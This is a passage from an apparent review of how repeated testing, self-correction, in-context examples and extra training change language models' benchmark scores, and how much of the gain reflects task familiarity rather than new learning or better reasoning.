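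One of the thirteen language tasks supports the same reading. Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.9% at labeling sentences as subjective or objective when it answered each question alone. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model probably misinterpreted or misapplied the labels. It scored 74.2% with its own answers as examples, but 89.2% with correct examples.

Gadetsky and colleagues state that the method requires a model that already does better with correct examples than without any, and in their view it invokes this existing ability to use examples. GPT-4o's much smaller gains, of one to three points, also fit the cueing explanation, since a model that already follows instructions well has less to gain from a cue. But cueing may not explain the whole effect, because a push towards consistency can also correct scattered mistakes if most of the answers in the prompt are right.

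That push can go wrong when too many of the answers are incorrect. In *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answer a large pool of questions and rate their confidence in each answer. They normally kept only the tenth of answers rated most confident as examples. With no correct examples, GPT-4o-mini improved on all 16 datasets. Its accuracy rose from 61.5 to 78% in sorting banking queries and from 36.4 to 38.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

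When the researchers added the models' answers to sixteen correct examples without screening those answers for confidence, the models did worse than with the examples alone in 20 of 32 comparisons. The gains with screening may be slightly too high, because the researchers did a mild form of evaluator tuning by reporting whichever number of examples worked best for each dataset.

### Retrying with the first answer in view

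In these experiments, the model's answers to some questions served as examples for others. An evaluator can instead show the model its own answer to a question and ask it to check that answer and try again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside feedback. It is the closest equivalent to a person retaking the same test while looking at their old, unmarked answers.

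In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated some of the early experiments that had reported optimistic results for self-correction, and found that accuracy fell. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. On a sample of GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the same kind of problems. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round because it often switched from correct to incorrect options.

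The earlier gains had other causes. Some researchers had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop, so it revised only wrong answers. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, but guessing would have produced most of this gain. Each question has five options, so two different guesses among the remaining four would correct half of the errors and bring the score to 87.9%. Retesting only the failed items produces the same kind of chance gain, though a smaller and more obvious one.

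In another case, the apparent gain from practice came from explaining the task better in the request for a revision than in the first prompt. The model had to write text under given constraints, and the original researchers reported that its score rose from 44% to 67% after revision. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision lowered its score to 75.1%.

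More recent models do better, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families (Mistral, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini) and counted how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. The gain is the first share minus the second. Some of their results follow, again in percent.

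| Test and model | First answer | After revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| BBEH with written answers, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2 | 43.4 | 14.8 | 9.6 |
| BBEH with multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.75 | 13.25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
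| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

SAT is a logic problem in which the solver sets variables to true or false to make a formula true. Finding such a setting is hard, but checking one only takes substitution. The models could therefore tell which of their answers were wrong, and they almost never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. On these two benchmarks, the models often had no simple way to check an answer, and many of their changes made the answers worse. Across the tasks in BBEH, the average gain correlated at 0.65 with how easy the answers were to verify, although two other language models rated how easy they were.

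Some of the small gains may come from random guessing. On Humanity's Last Exam, four of the five models started between 9.5 and 16.5%. If a question had seven options, blind guessing would score about 14%, so a model below that level could improve by changing its answers at random. That could explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11 to 13.5%, but it is less likely to explain DeepSeek's rise to 20%.

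Stronger models don't always correct a larger share of their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected their errors at a higher rate, apparently because stronger models' errors were deeper. The figures from Stav and colleagues only partly match this finding. On the written BBEH tasks, Gemini 3 Pro corrected about 9% of its errors, while the other models corrected 14 to 24%. On SAT, however, Gemini 3 Pro made few errors and corrected all of them.

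These gains may come from the extra computation that revision gives the model rather than from seeing the old answer. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with several independent attempts, but Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. When copies of the model debated and produced nine responses in all, the score was 83.0%, but a majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%. Neither study shows whether a model that has revised its answer to one SAT problem does better on the next problem, which is what practice usually means in people.

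### When earlier errors lower the score

Apart from making them tired, taking a test rarely causes people to do worse when they take it again. A model that has its earlier attempts in the context could realistically do worse because of them.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before solving the problem afresh. The solutions came from three of the better open models on each task. One incorrect solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 51.9% to 17.5% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Stronger models lost much less. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on problems from the following year, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.4% on another competition. These sets have only 10 to 21 problems each, but most of the open models also lost accuracy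 on larger sets of science, code and puzzle questions.

Most models still did worse after seeing the faulty draft, even when the prompt stated that it was incorrect. To find out why, the researchers used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because they could draw each solution as a tree of operations and count the edits between two trees. Solutions written after seeing the draft were more similar to it than solutions written without it, so the models were repeating part of its structure even when they didn't copy its answer.

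Cheng and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS-20B its own previous answer, right or wrong, round after round. Its accuracy gradually declined, whereas people's scores rose when they repeated working-memory tests. A majority vote over independent attempts by the model kept improving.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted the same wrong answer in one or more earlier turns of a conversation, as if the model had given it. On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37%. The accuracy of smaller open models fell by 10 to 42% after one planted error and by 24 to 62% after five. On questions with four options, 75 to 99% of the smaller models' wrong answers matched the planted one after it had been repeated ten times. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match about a third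 of the time.

The leading models lose much more here than in the work by Cheng and colleagues, possibly because nobody told these models to check the earlier answers. A planted error that appears five times is also an extreme case. The transcript of an ordinary first test contains many different questions, each answered once and often correctly. Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally help, so the effect of a transcript on a repeated item should depend on how well the model did the first time.

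Removing the conversation history can restore performance, but not for every model. Dutta and colleagues took facts that a model knew, pressed it as a user might until it accepted a false answer, and then asked the original question again. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the full conversation in context, and in 42 of 46 when they replaced the conversation with a neutral one. Similar comparisons for Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no reliable difference. Six models hosted by other companies answered 79 of 87 questions correctly with the history and 75 of 87 without it. The loss of accuracy in this study came from a user's insistence, not practice, so the study is mainly useful for showing how to measure the effect of a history.

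Errors can also build up inside a single long test. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for successive steps of reasoning. Let q be the chance of failure at the first step, and c the amount that each earlier failure adds to the chance of another. The chance of failure at step t is then approximately

q_t ≈ q(1 + c)^(t−1)

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, and the paper does not fit it to data. For twenty puzzles in one prompt, with q = 10% and c = 0.05, it gives a 25% chance of failure on the last puzzle and an average of about 17% across all twenty. If each puzzle had its own episode, the average would stay at 10%.

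An evaluator could easily mistake such a loss for a benefit of teaching. Suppose she runs the first test and an untaught retest in one long conversation, but gives the lesson and the taught retest in a new conversation. If earlier errors lower the untaught score by ten points, the taught score will be ten points higher even if the lesson is useless.

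## When examples in the prompt are the teaching, what do they teach?

The lesson on the made-up notation explains a rule, works through six puzzles and shows how to write the answer. Many prompts teach mainly through such worked examples. Even one example shows the kind of question, the possible answers and how to write them, and it pairs a question with its correct answer. Only the pairing could teach the model a rule it doesn't know. Researchers have tried to measure what each kind of information contributes, usually by corrupting one part of the examples and keeping the rest.

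### Examples with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models on up to 26 datasets, with sixteen examples from each. The models had to classify a text, such as a review as positive or negative, or choose between given options. The largest model was GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and the others had between 0.8 and 13 billion. The researchers compared a prompt without examples, one with correctly labelled examples, and one with the same examples labelled at random.

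Examples with correct labels usually raised scores well above those without examples, and random labels preserved most of the gain. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even examples with only wrong labels often helped. With these, MetaICL, a small model with extra training in the use of examples, kept 92% of its gain on classification and all of it on multiple choice, but GPT-J lost nearly ten points on classification.

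To find out what the examples did contribute, the researchers removed other parts of them. They also determined the models' answers in two ways. The direct method picks the most probable label given the text, and the channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable.

| Examples in the prompt | What they lack | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts with random labels | Correct pairing | 0 to 5 points below correct examples |
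| Unrelated sentences with random labels | The right kind of text | Usually another 3 to 16 points lower |
| Real texts with random English words as labels | The possible answers | Another 5 to 16 points lower (direct), 0 to 2 (channel) |
| Texts without labels | Labels and the paired layout | Similar to no examples, or worse |
| Labels without texts | Texts and the paired layout | Similar to no examples, or worse |

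The layout mattered a great deal. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of its classification gain when the prompt paired unrelated sentences with random labels. (Unlabelled questions have helped in later work, which used newer models and often many more questions.)

Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned in their original training which texts go with the word "positive", and that the examples mainly showed them which task to do. In the terms used here, most of the gain was format familiarity (ΔF). This was the average result, but on a set of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. The tasks were also ones a model could answer correctly from what it already knew, whereas random answers to the right-to-left puzzles would be useless to a model that didn't know the rule.

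### Recognising a task or learning one

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) called the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it can already do. In task learning, it picks up a new relation between questions and answers. A model that only recognises tasks would answer the same way regardless of how the prompt paired the example texts with labels.

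The researchers separated recognition from learning with three versions of each prompt. The "gold" version had correct labels, so a model could use both. The "random" version had random labels, which left only recognition. In the "abstract" version, numbers, letters or symbols replaced the meaningful labels, and the prompt did not describe the task. For example, all positive reviews might be labeled 1 and all negative ones 0. Because models tend to associate 0 with negative texts, the researchers randomly reassigned the labels for each prompt. A model could therefore answer correctly only by using the input-label pairs in the prompt.

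The experiments covered 14 models from three families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT) on 16 classification datasets. Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat with larger models and more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about ten points above guessing with eight examples. Scores with abstract labels started lower but climbed with both model size and number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. With 32, the largest models did clearly better with abstract labels than with random ones.

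Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models of at most 13 billion weights, which limits their conclusion. In larger models, Pan and colleagues found a growing gap between results with correct labels and results with random ones, so the pairing of inputs with labels did contribute to the gain.

However, a model may need to learn very little to use an abstract label. If it can already tell positive from negative reviews, it only has to find out which group is called 1. There are two possible assignments, so one correct example is enough. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have mapped the examples back to familiar concepts, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Progress was also slower on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The right-to-left puzzles are a stricter test because a model that has never seen the rule can't solve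 them by attaching a new label to a skill it already has.

### How much of the gain is in the form of the answer?

The early studies often scored a model by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels. Chat models write free text, so they can lose points by giving an answer the scoring program doesn't accept. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the gain from examples came from models giving more answers in an accepted form. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5, a Llama 2 model and a Mistral model on nine classification datasets, with five examples per prompt.

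They sorted answers into three groups. Some named a label outside the permitted set, such as "neutral" when the choices were positive and negative. Others gave a permitted label in wording that the program didn't recognise. The rest were in an acceptable form, whether right or wrong. The researchers then tracked how each answer changed when they added examples and divided the gain into three parts:

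label set = (right answers that moved into the permitted set − right answers that moved out) / N

format = (right answers whose wording became acceptable − right answers whose wording stopped being so) / N

discrimination = (wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) / N

N is the number of questions, and the last line counts only answers that were in an acceptable form both times. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without examples. It gives 20 answers outside the permitted set, 10 in unrecognised wording, and 70 in an acceptable form, of which 50 are right. With examples, every answer has an acceptable form. The model now gets 12 of the 20 questions it had answered outside the permitted set right, and seven of the 10 it had answered in unrecognised wording. Among the other 70, eight wrong answers become right and seven right ones become wrong. The score rises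 from 50 to 70, and 12 of those 20 points come from the label set, seven from format and one from discrimination.

The real results were similar. The label set and format helped for every model and dataset. Discrimination was unstable, and on each dataset at least one model got worse at choosing between the labels. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with wrong ones sharply reduced discrimination but hardly changed the other two parts, which explains why wrong labels can do so little damage to the total.

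A detailed instruction listing the permitted labels raised scores about as much as the examples did, except with Llama 2. Once the prompt contained that instruction, examples added almost nothing. If an evaluator compares a terse first prompt with a prompt full of examples, the difference in scores may therefore reflect the lack of a clear instruction in the first prompt.

The method probably gives the label set too much credit. If a model stops answering "neutral" and correctly chooses "positive", the label set gets the full point, even if the examples also helped the model choose. Some of those points are luck, since a guess between two labels is right half the time. The comparison with the instruction avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the points are divided.

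### Worked solutions to mathematics problems

In mathematics, each example usually contains a whole chain of reasoning, which could teach more than a label can. Min and colleagues cite early work by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, who found that pairing problems with the solutions to other problems significantly lowered scores, while wrong equations lowered them less than expected.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested newer open models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, on GSM8K and the harder MATH problem set. Some widely used scoring programs for GSM8K take the last number in the output as the answer. The prompt told the models to put the answer in a box, so these programs marked a correct solution wrong if another number came after the box. Examples seemed to raise scores because they led models to finish with the answer.

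The researchers showed this by blanking out the examples in stages, under the old scoring. Scores fell as they removed more, but the examples still helped when all that remained was "So the answer is", a phrase that contains no mathematics. The benefit disappeared when they removed that phrase too.

The researchers then corrected the scoring and tried several ways of choosing eight examples. The stronger models usually scored no higher with examples than with the plain instruction, and when they did, the margin was often only about 0.2 points. Solutions written by more capable models worked better than the standard ones and occasionally beat the plain instruction, as with Qwen2.5-72B on MATH. But that model did about as well when the researchers replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", so it was probably relying mostly on the instruction.

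Weaker models benefited more from the examples. Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen-7B and Llama 3.2 1B still improved significantly after the correction. Cheng, Pan and colleagues suggest that the examples supplied intermediate steps that these models struggled to produce on their own. So a prompt that only teaches some models where to put their answers can help others reason better.

These results cover school and competition mathematics, which the stronger models had clearly already learned. They don't show what a strong model can learn from examples of a task that is new to it.

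### Can examples teach an unfamiliar rule?

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, counts in-context learning as genuine only if the model succeeds on a task that was absent from its original training. Random labels can't test this, so researchers have tried giving models examples that conflict with what the models already know.

Flipped labels are the simplest case. The prompt consistently calls positive reviews negative and negative ones positive, and a model that learns from these examples should do the same. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reports that they overrode the labels' usual meanings in 0% of cases. That figure probably depends on a strict definition of success, since a model that guessed would sometimes give the flipped label by chance. *Understanding In-Context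 Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models learned flipped labels on tasks that depended on understanding a text. Two of them had only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, so small size alone can't explain the failure in the first study.

Flipping labels still leaves the model a familiar distinction to use. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) describes a way to disguise the questions too, by consistently replacing tokens in the examples with other tokens. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, went further and built tasks from random tokens. In one task, each example lists three unrelated words and then repeats the second, and the model has to do the same with three new words. The exact sequences are unlikely to have appeared in the training data.

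The Pythia models could follow such patterns, so they were not simply repeating memorised text. But they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens, whereas a program that copied the second word would work equally well for any word. Niu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but falls short of a general algorithm.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show how the same kind of network can learn either strategy. They trained small transformers on sequences built from ten possible states, in which the probability of the next state depended only on the current one. Each sequence came from one of K random processes. When K was small, the network learned to identify which process had produced a sequence and use the probabilities it had stored for that process. When K was large, it learned to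 count how often one state followed another in the sequence itself.

Identifying a stored process takes fewer observations than counting, but it works only on processes the network was trained on, while counting also works on new ones. At intermediate values of K, networks first learned to count, and with more training they switched to identifying stored processes. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but they show that success on familiar tasks is poor evidence of what a model will do with a new one. In full-sized language models, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes recognizing a known task and learning a new one to different attention heads, the parts of the network that retrieve information from earlier in the context.

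For the right-to-left puzzles, recognition and learning lead to different predictions. For example, 9 @ 4 @ 1 doesn't appear in the lesson. Working from right to left gives 9 − (4 − 1), or 6, while ordinary subtraction gives 4.

| | If the model only recognises familiar tasks | If it infers the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to 9 @ 4 @ 1 | 4 | 6 |
| More worked examples | Little change once the task is clear | More correct answers |
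| Random answers in the examples | Little change | The gain disappears |

A puzzle such as 8 @ 3 can't distinguish the two rules, because both give 5. If an evaluator included many such puzzles, a model that had only recognised subtraction would appear to have learned the rule.

Recognition may also be more flexible than the table assumes. One influential theory, which Pan and colleagues attribute to Xie and colleagues, treats examples as evidence about which known task the prompt contains:

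P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

Suppose a model has seen right-to-left calculation before but gives it a prior probability of only 1%, with 99% for ordinary subtraction. If each example has a probability of 0.95 under the right-to-left rule and 0.05 under ordinary subtraction, the probability of the right-to-left rule rises to 16% after one example, 78% after two and 99% after three. If the prior probability were zero, no number of examples would raise it. Performance improves with more examples even though the model is only choosing between rules it already knows. A steady rise in the score therefore shows that the model used the examples, but not that the rule was new to it.

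### Measuring a model's zone of proximal development

Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, apply Vygotsky's concept to individual questions. A question is in a model's zone if the model fails it without examples but succeeds with them:

zone = {x : F(answer without examples) < τ and F(answer with examples) > τ}

Here x is a question, F scores the answer and τ is the pass mark. Questions the model solves without examples form a second group, and questions it fails both with and without examples form a third.

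They measured these groups for eight Llama models on GSM8K and on EZStance, where the model has to classify a text as for, against or neutral towards something. Because the result depends on the examples, they looked for the best ones for each question. They collected candidates that resembled the question and its correct answer, or the correct answer alone, and added some dissimilar ones. They then built the prompt one example at a time, always adding the candidate that made the correct answer most probable. They call the chosen examples Oracle demonstrations.

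With these examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct did about as well on GSM8K as the two 70-billion-parameter models. A standard method that picks examples by their similarity to the question scored about 20 percentage points lower on average than the Oracle method. Cui and Sachan conclude that much of the potential of in-context learning remains unused, and they call their zone a lower bound because better examples may exist.

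The measured zone is a lower bound on the questions for which some set of examples produces the right answer. It may be much too high as a measure of what the model can learn, because the procedure uses the answer key to choose the examples. On EZStance, the procedure can fill the prompt with examples that have the correct label. Long and colleagues found that models tend to follow the labels of similar examples. When they took similar examples only from the correct class, their Llama 2 and Mistral models got much better at choosing the label. Similar examples from the wrong classes made all four models do worse than randomly chosen examples. Their Llama 2 model, the 13-billion-weight chat version, is also one of the eight that Cui and Sachan tested. A model that copied the most common label in the prompt could therefore appear to have a wide zone without learning anything about stance.

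Choosing the best of many prompts also takes advantage of chance. If any one set of examples has a 20% probability of leading to the right answer, and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of ten sets works is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The Oracle method doesn't try ten complete prompts, and the outcomes for one question are unlikely to be independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. But the effect is in the same direction, and the zone contains only questions the model failed the first time.

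The zone also doesn't subtract the harm that examples do. When Cui and Sachan used the similarity method, up to 14% of all GSM8K questions and 18% of EZStance questions went from right to wrong. For Llama 3 70B, the losses outweighed the gains. Their definition still counts these questions as ones the model can solve unaided. The first test used minimal instructions, so some questions may be in the zone only because the examples clarified the format.

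Cui and Sachan also tried to predict which questions each model would solve, without using information about the examples. They started from a formula much like Embretson's:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·α − d + g θᶜ·αᶜ))

The term θ·α measures how well the model's skills match the question, d is the question's difficulty, and θᶜ·αᶜ is the extra help from examples. The switch g is 1 when the prompt contains examples and 0 otherwise. Like Embretson's modifiability, θᶜ·αᶜ combines every reason the second score differs from the first.

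The formula predicted success with examples better on GSM8K than on EZStance. Given one question that a model solved and one that it failed, the formula ranks them correctly about 82% of the time on GSM8K and 66% on EZStance, where guessing would give 50%. Cui and Sachan suggest that success on some tasks depends more on which examples the prompt contains. We would also expect this if models were copying labels on EZStance.

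Choosing examples without using the answer to the question under test, as the similarity method does, would give a fairer estimate. An evaluator could also run the Oracle search with a wrong answer as its target. If the search led the model to the wrong answer almost as often as to the right one, the zone would mostly reflect how easily examples sway the model.

### Explanations and examples in a grammar book

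Lessons for people normally explain a rule and show examples of it. A study of Kalamang, a recently documented language, tested the effects of explanations and examples separately. Earlier researchers had put a Kalamang grammar book into a model's prompt and reported that the model could then translate between Kalamang and English. Kalamang appears to have been absent from the model's training data, so the model could not have learned the vocabulary by recognizing a task it already knew.

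Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's translated sentences and words, less than a fifth of the text, from its grammatical explanations. They gave different versions of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 100 sentences. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with the correct one.

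| Material in the prompt | Length (tokens) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Translated sentences with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| A few sentences chosen for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

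When translating into English, the model did slightly better with the translated material alone than with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the translated sentences more clearly and added word-by-word notes. Another 400 translated sentences helped more than the explanations did. Adding them to a plain list of the book's sentence pairs raised the score from 26.6 to 33.4 into Kalamang and from 33.1 to 38.5 into English. With the word list also in the prompt, the scores were 40.7 and 46.6.

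The explanations helped when the model had nothing else, but perhaps not because of the grammar in them. The researchers counted how many distinct words in the test sentences also appeared in each prompt. This count predicted the scores well, including those for the explanations alone, so the explanations seem to have helped mainly by mentioning useful words. However, the analysis compares only a limited number of prompts, and a prompt with more vocabulary may also be better in other ways.

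Aycock and colleagues repeated the test with Nepali and Guarani, which were probably in the model's training data. The Nepali book made almost no difference. For translation into Guarani, the whole book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2, and the explanations alone lowered it to 19.3. Accurate teaching material can therefore lower a score.

Translation may be a poor test of whether a model understands grammatical explanations, so the researchers also asked the model for word-by-word grammatical analyses of Kalamang sentences. It labelled 45.4% of the word parts correctly with the translated material, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with only the explanations. Adding a short summary of the language's main grammatical features to the translated material raised the score to 46.1%, but with 97 test sentences, that gain is too small to show that the summary helped. The same summary raised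 the model's accuracy at telling original sentences from scrambled versions by up to three percentage points.

The Kalamang gains are better evidence of task learning than the gains with abstract labels, because the model had to get the meanings of unfamiliar words from its prompt. But the study tested the whole book with only one model, and the book describes the language for linguists and was not written to teach it. The study's results don't show that explaining a single short rule, such as the one for the right-to-left puzzles, would be equally ineffective.

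## How much of the gain from further training is familiarity with the task?

Developers often claim that further training has made a model better at reasoning, usually based on its scores on a set of mathematics problems before and after the training. A higher score may mean that the model reasons better, but it may also mean that the model has learned how to set out its answers on this kind of test, or that the training has brought back answers from text it had already seen.

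### Giving every model the same preparation

Many of these studies measure the gain from further training as the difference in score between a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a fine-tuned version of it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argued that such differences partly reflect how familiar each model already is with the task. They proposed train-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same task-relevant training before comparing them.

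Suppose one model has seen thousands of multiple-choice questions and scores 60%, while another has seen hardly any and scores 45%. After both train on the same thousand practice questions, the first scores 62% and the second 61%. Most of the original 15-point gap came from something practice questions could supply.

According to Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, the original version of this method used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce solutions from a training set. They report that this version and later work by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt together removed apparent gaps between older and newer models and made rankings agree better across related tests.

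A training set that resembles the test can be hard to find. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, but the questions supplied for training on it are largely reading comprehension. AIME, a mathematics competition, has no official training set. An evaluator's choice of training set could also change a comparison considerably. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on a thousand solutions from each of four collections, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points.

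### One known answer, then majority votes

Wang and Heckel therefore replaced the training set with reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question and a program gives each a reward. Training then makes the better-rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable. The variant they used, GRPO, compares each answer with the rest of its group:

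advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers to a question receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

In the first of the method's two stages, the model trains repeatedly on a single question whose answer the evaluator knows. For MATH-500, the question was one of the easiest problems. This stage is meant to teach the model to write out a solution and put the answer where the scoring program reads it.

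In the second stage, the model trains on the test questions without the answer key. It writes 32 answers to each question, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Suppose 13 of the 32 are correct and no wrong answer appears more than four times. The correct answer is the most common, so training can push its probability from 41% towards 100%. If 15 of the answers shared the same mistake, the same process would push the score on that question towards zero. The second stage therefore works only if the model's most common answer is usually right.

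A test of medical diagnosis shows why the first stage can be necessary. The model reads a patient's records and chooses among four conditions. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. That answer won every vote, and the model scored 25.0%, the same as guessing. Including one known case of each condition in the first stage prevented this collapse. On MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was already strong, the votes improved its score even without the first stage.

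The procedure takes longer than an ordinary test but less time than supervised fine-tuning. For one small model on GSM8K, testing alone took 19 minutes, the two stages plus testing took about two hours, and fine-tuning plus testing took more than ten hours. The method is poorly suited to programming because two correct programs may look quite different, and majority voting would not count them as the same answer.

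### What happened to the 27-point gap

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27.07 percentage points higher than the base model on average. After every model had gone through both stages, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model outscored several of the fine-tuned versions. The pattern was similar for a smaller Qwen model and its fine-tuned versions, and for a pair of Llama models.

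| Llama-3.2-3B models | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after both stages | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Fine-tuned (Oat-Zero) | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

The base model could hardly have learned competition mathematics from one known answer and its own votes, so it must already have been able to solve many of these problems. Its published score of 0.6% is therefore almost useless as a measure of its mathematical ability. Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the gains in the literature come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

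DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept its lead. Its developers had used distillation, meaning they trained it on a stronger model's output. This difference makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already writes at least sometimes, whereas a stronger model's solutions may contain steps the weaker model would never have written. The result also shows that the two stages don't make all models equal regardless of skill.

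However, the 27-point figure compares results from different sources. The scores before the two stages come from the original papers, while those after them come from Wang and Heckel's own tests, so the prompts, length limits and scoring may differ. The fine-tuned Llama model scored lower after the extra training than in its original paper, so either the training harmed it or the new conditions were harder. Harder conditions could shrink a gap without any change in familiarity, but they can't explain the base model's rise from 0.6% to 40.5%.

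The rankings are better evidence because they don't rely on other papers' scores. GSM8K requires a numerical answer and MathQA is multiple choice, but both test mathematical problem solving, so they should rank models similarly. When Wang and Heckel tested the models directly, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.58. After both stages, it was 0.91. Rankings on GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, which have a similar format, agreed both before and after the two stages. This suggests that unfamiliar formats had distorted the direct comparison.

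### Did the models learn the test questions?

One objection is that the second stage trains each model on the questions it will later answer. This is item exposure, even without the answer key. A model might settle on an answer to each question during training and repeat it on the test.

Wang and Heckel randomly split MATH-500 into two halves of 250 problems, trained models on one half, and tested them on both. Accuracy was almost identical, and only slightly lower on the half the models had not trained on. Very little of the gain therefore depended on having seen those particular questions.

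The check covers only one test and models with at most 3 billion weights. It is less reassuring for AIME because the second stage used only 60 questions, and more repetition gives a model more opportunity to learn particular answers. Training ran for 300 steps with four questions in each, so each AIME question appeared about twenty times, compared with about five in the split-half check.

A model's original training may also have included all 500 problems. No split of MATH-500 could reveal this, because both halves would benefit equally and their scores would still match.

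### Does equal training remove only familiarity?

The second stage is very similar to the training that produced many of the fine-tuned versions. Their developers used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and Wang and Heckel then did the same with the base model. If the developers' training had improved reasoning, Wang and Heckel's might have improved the base model's reasoning in the same way, and the gap would also have closed. The fine-tuned versions would have gained less from the extra training because they had already had most of the benefit.

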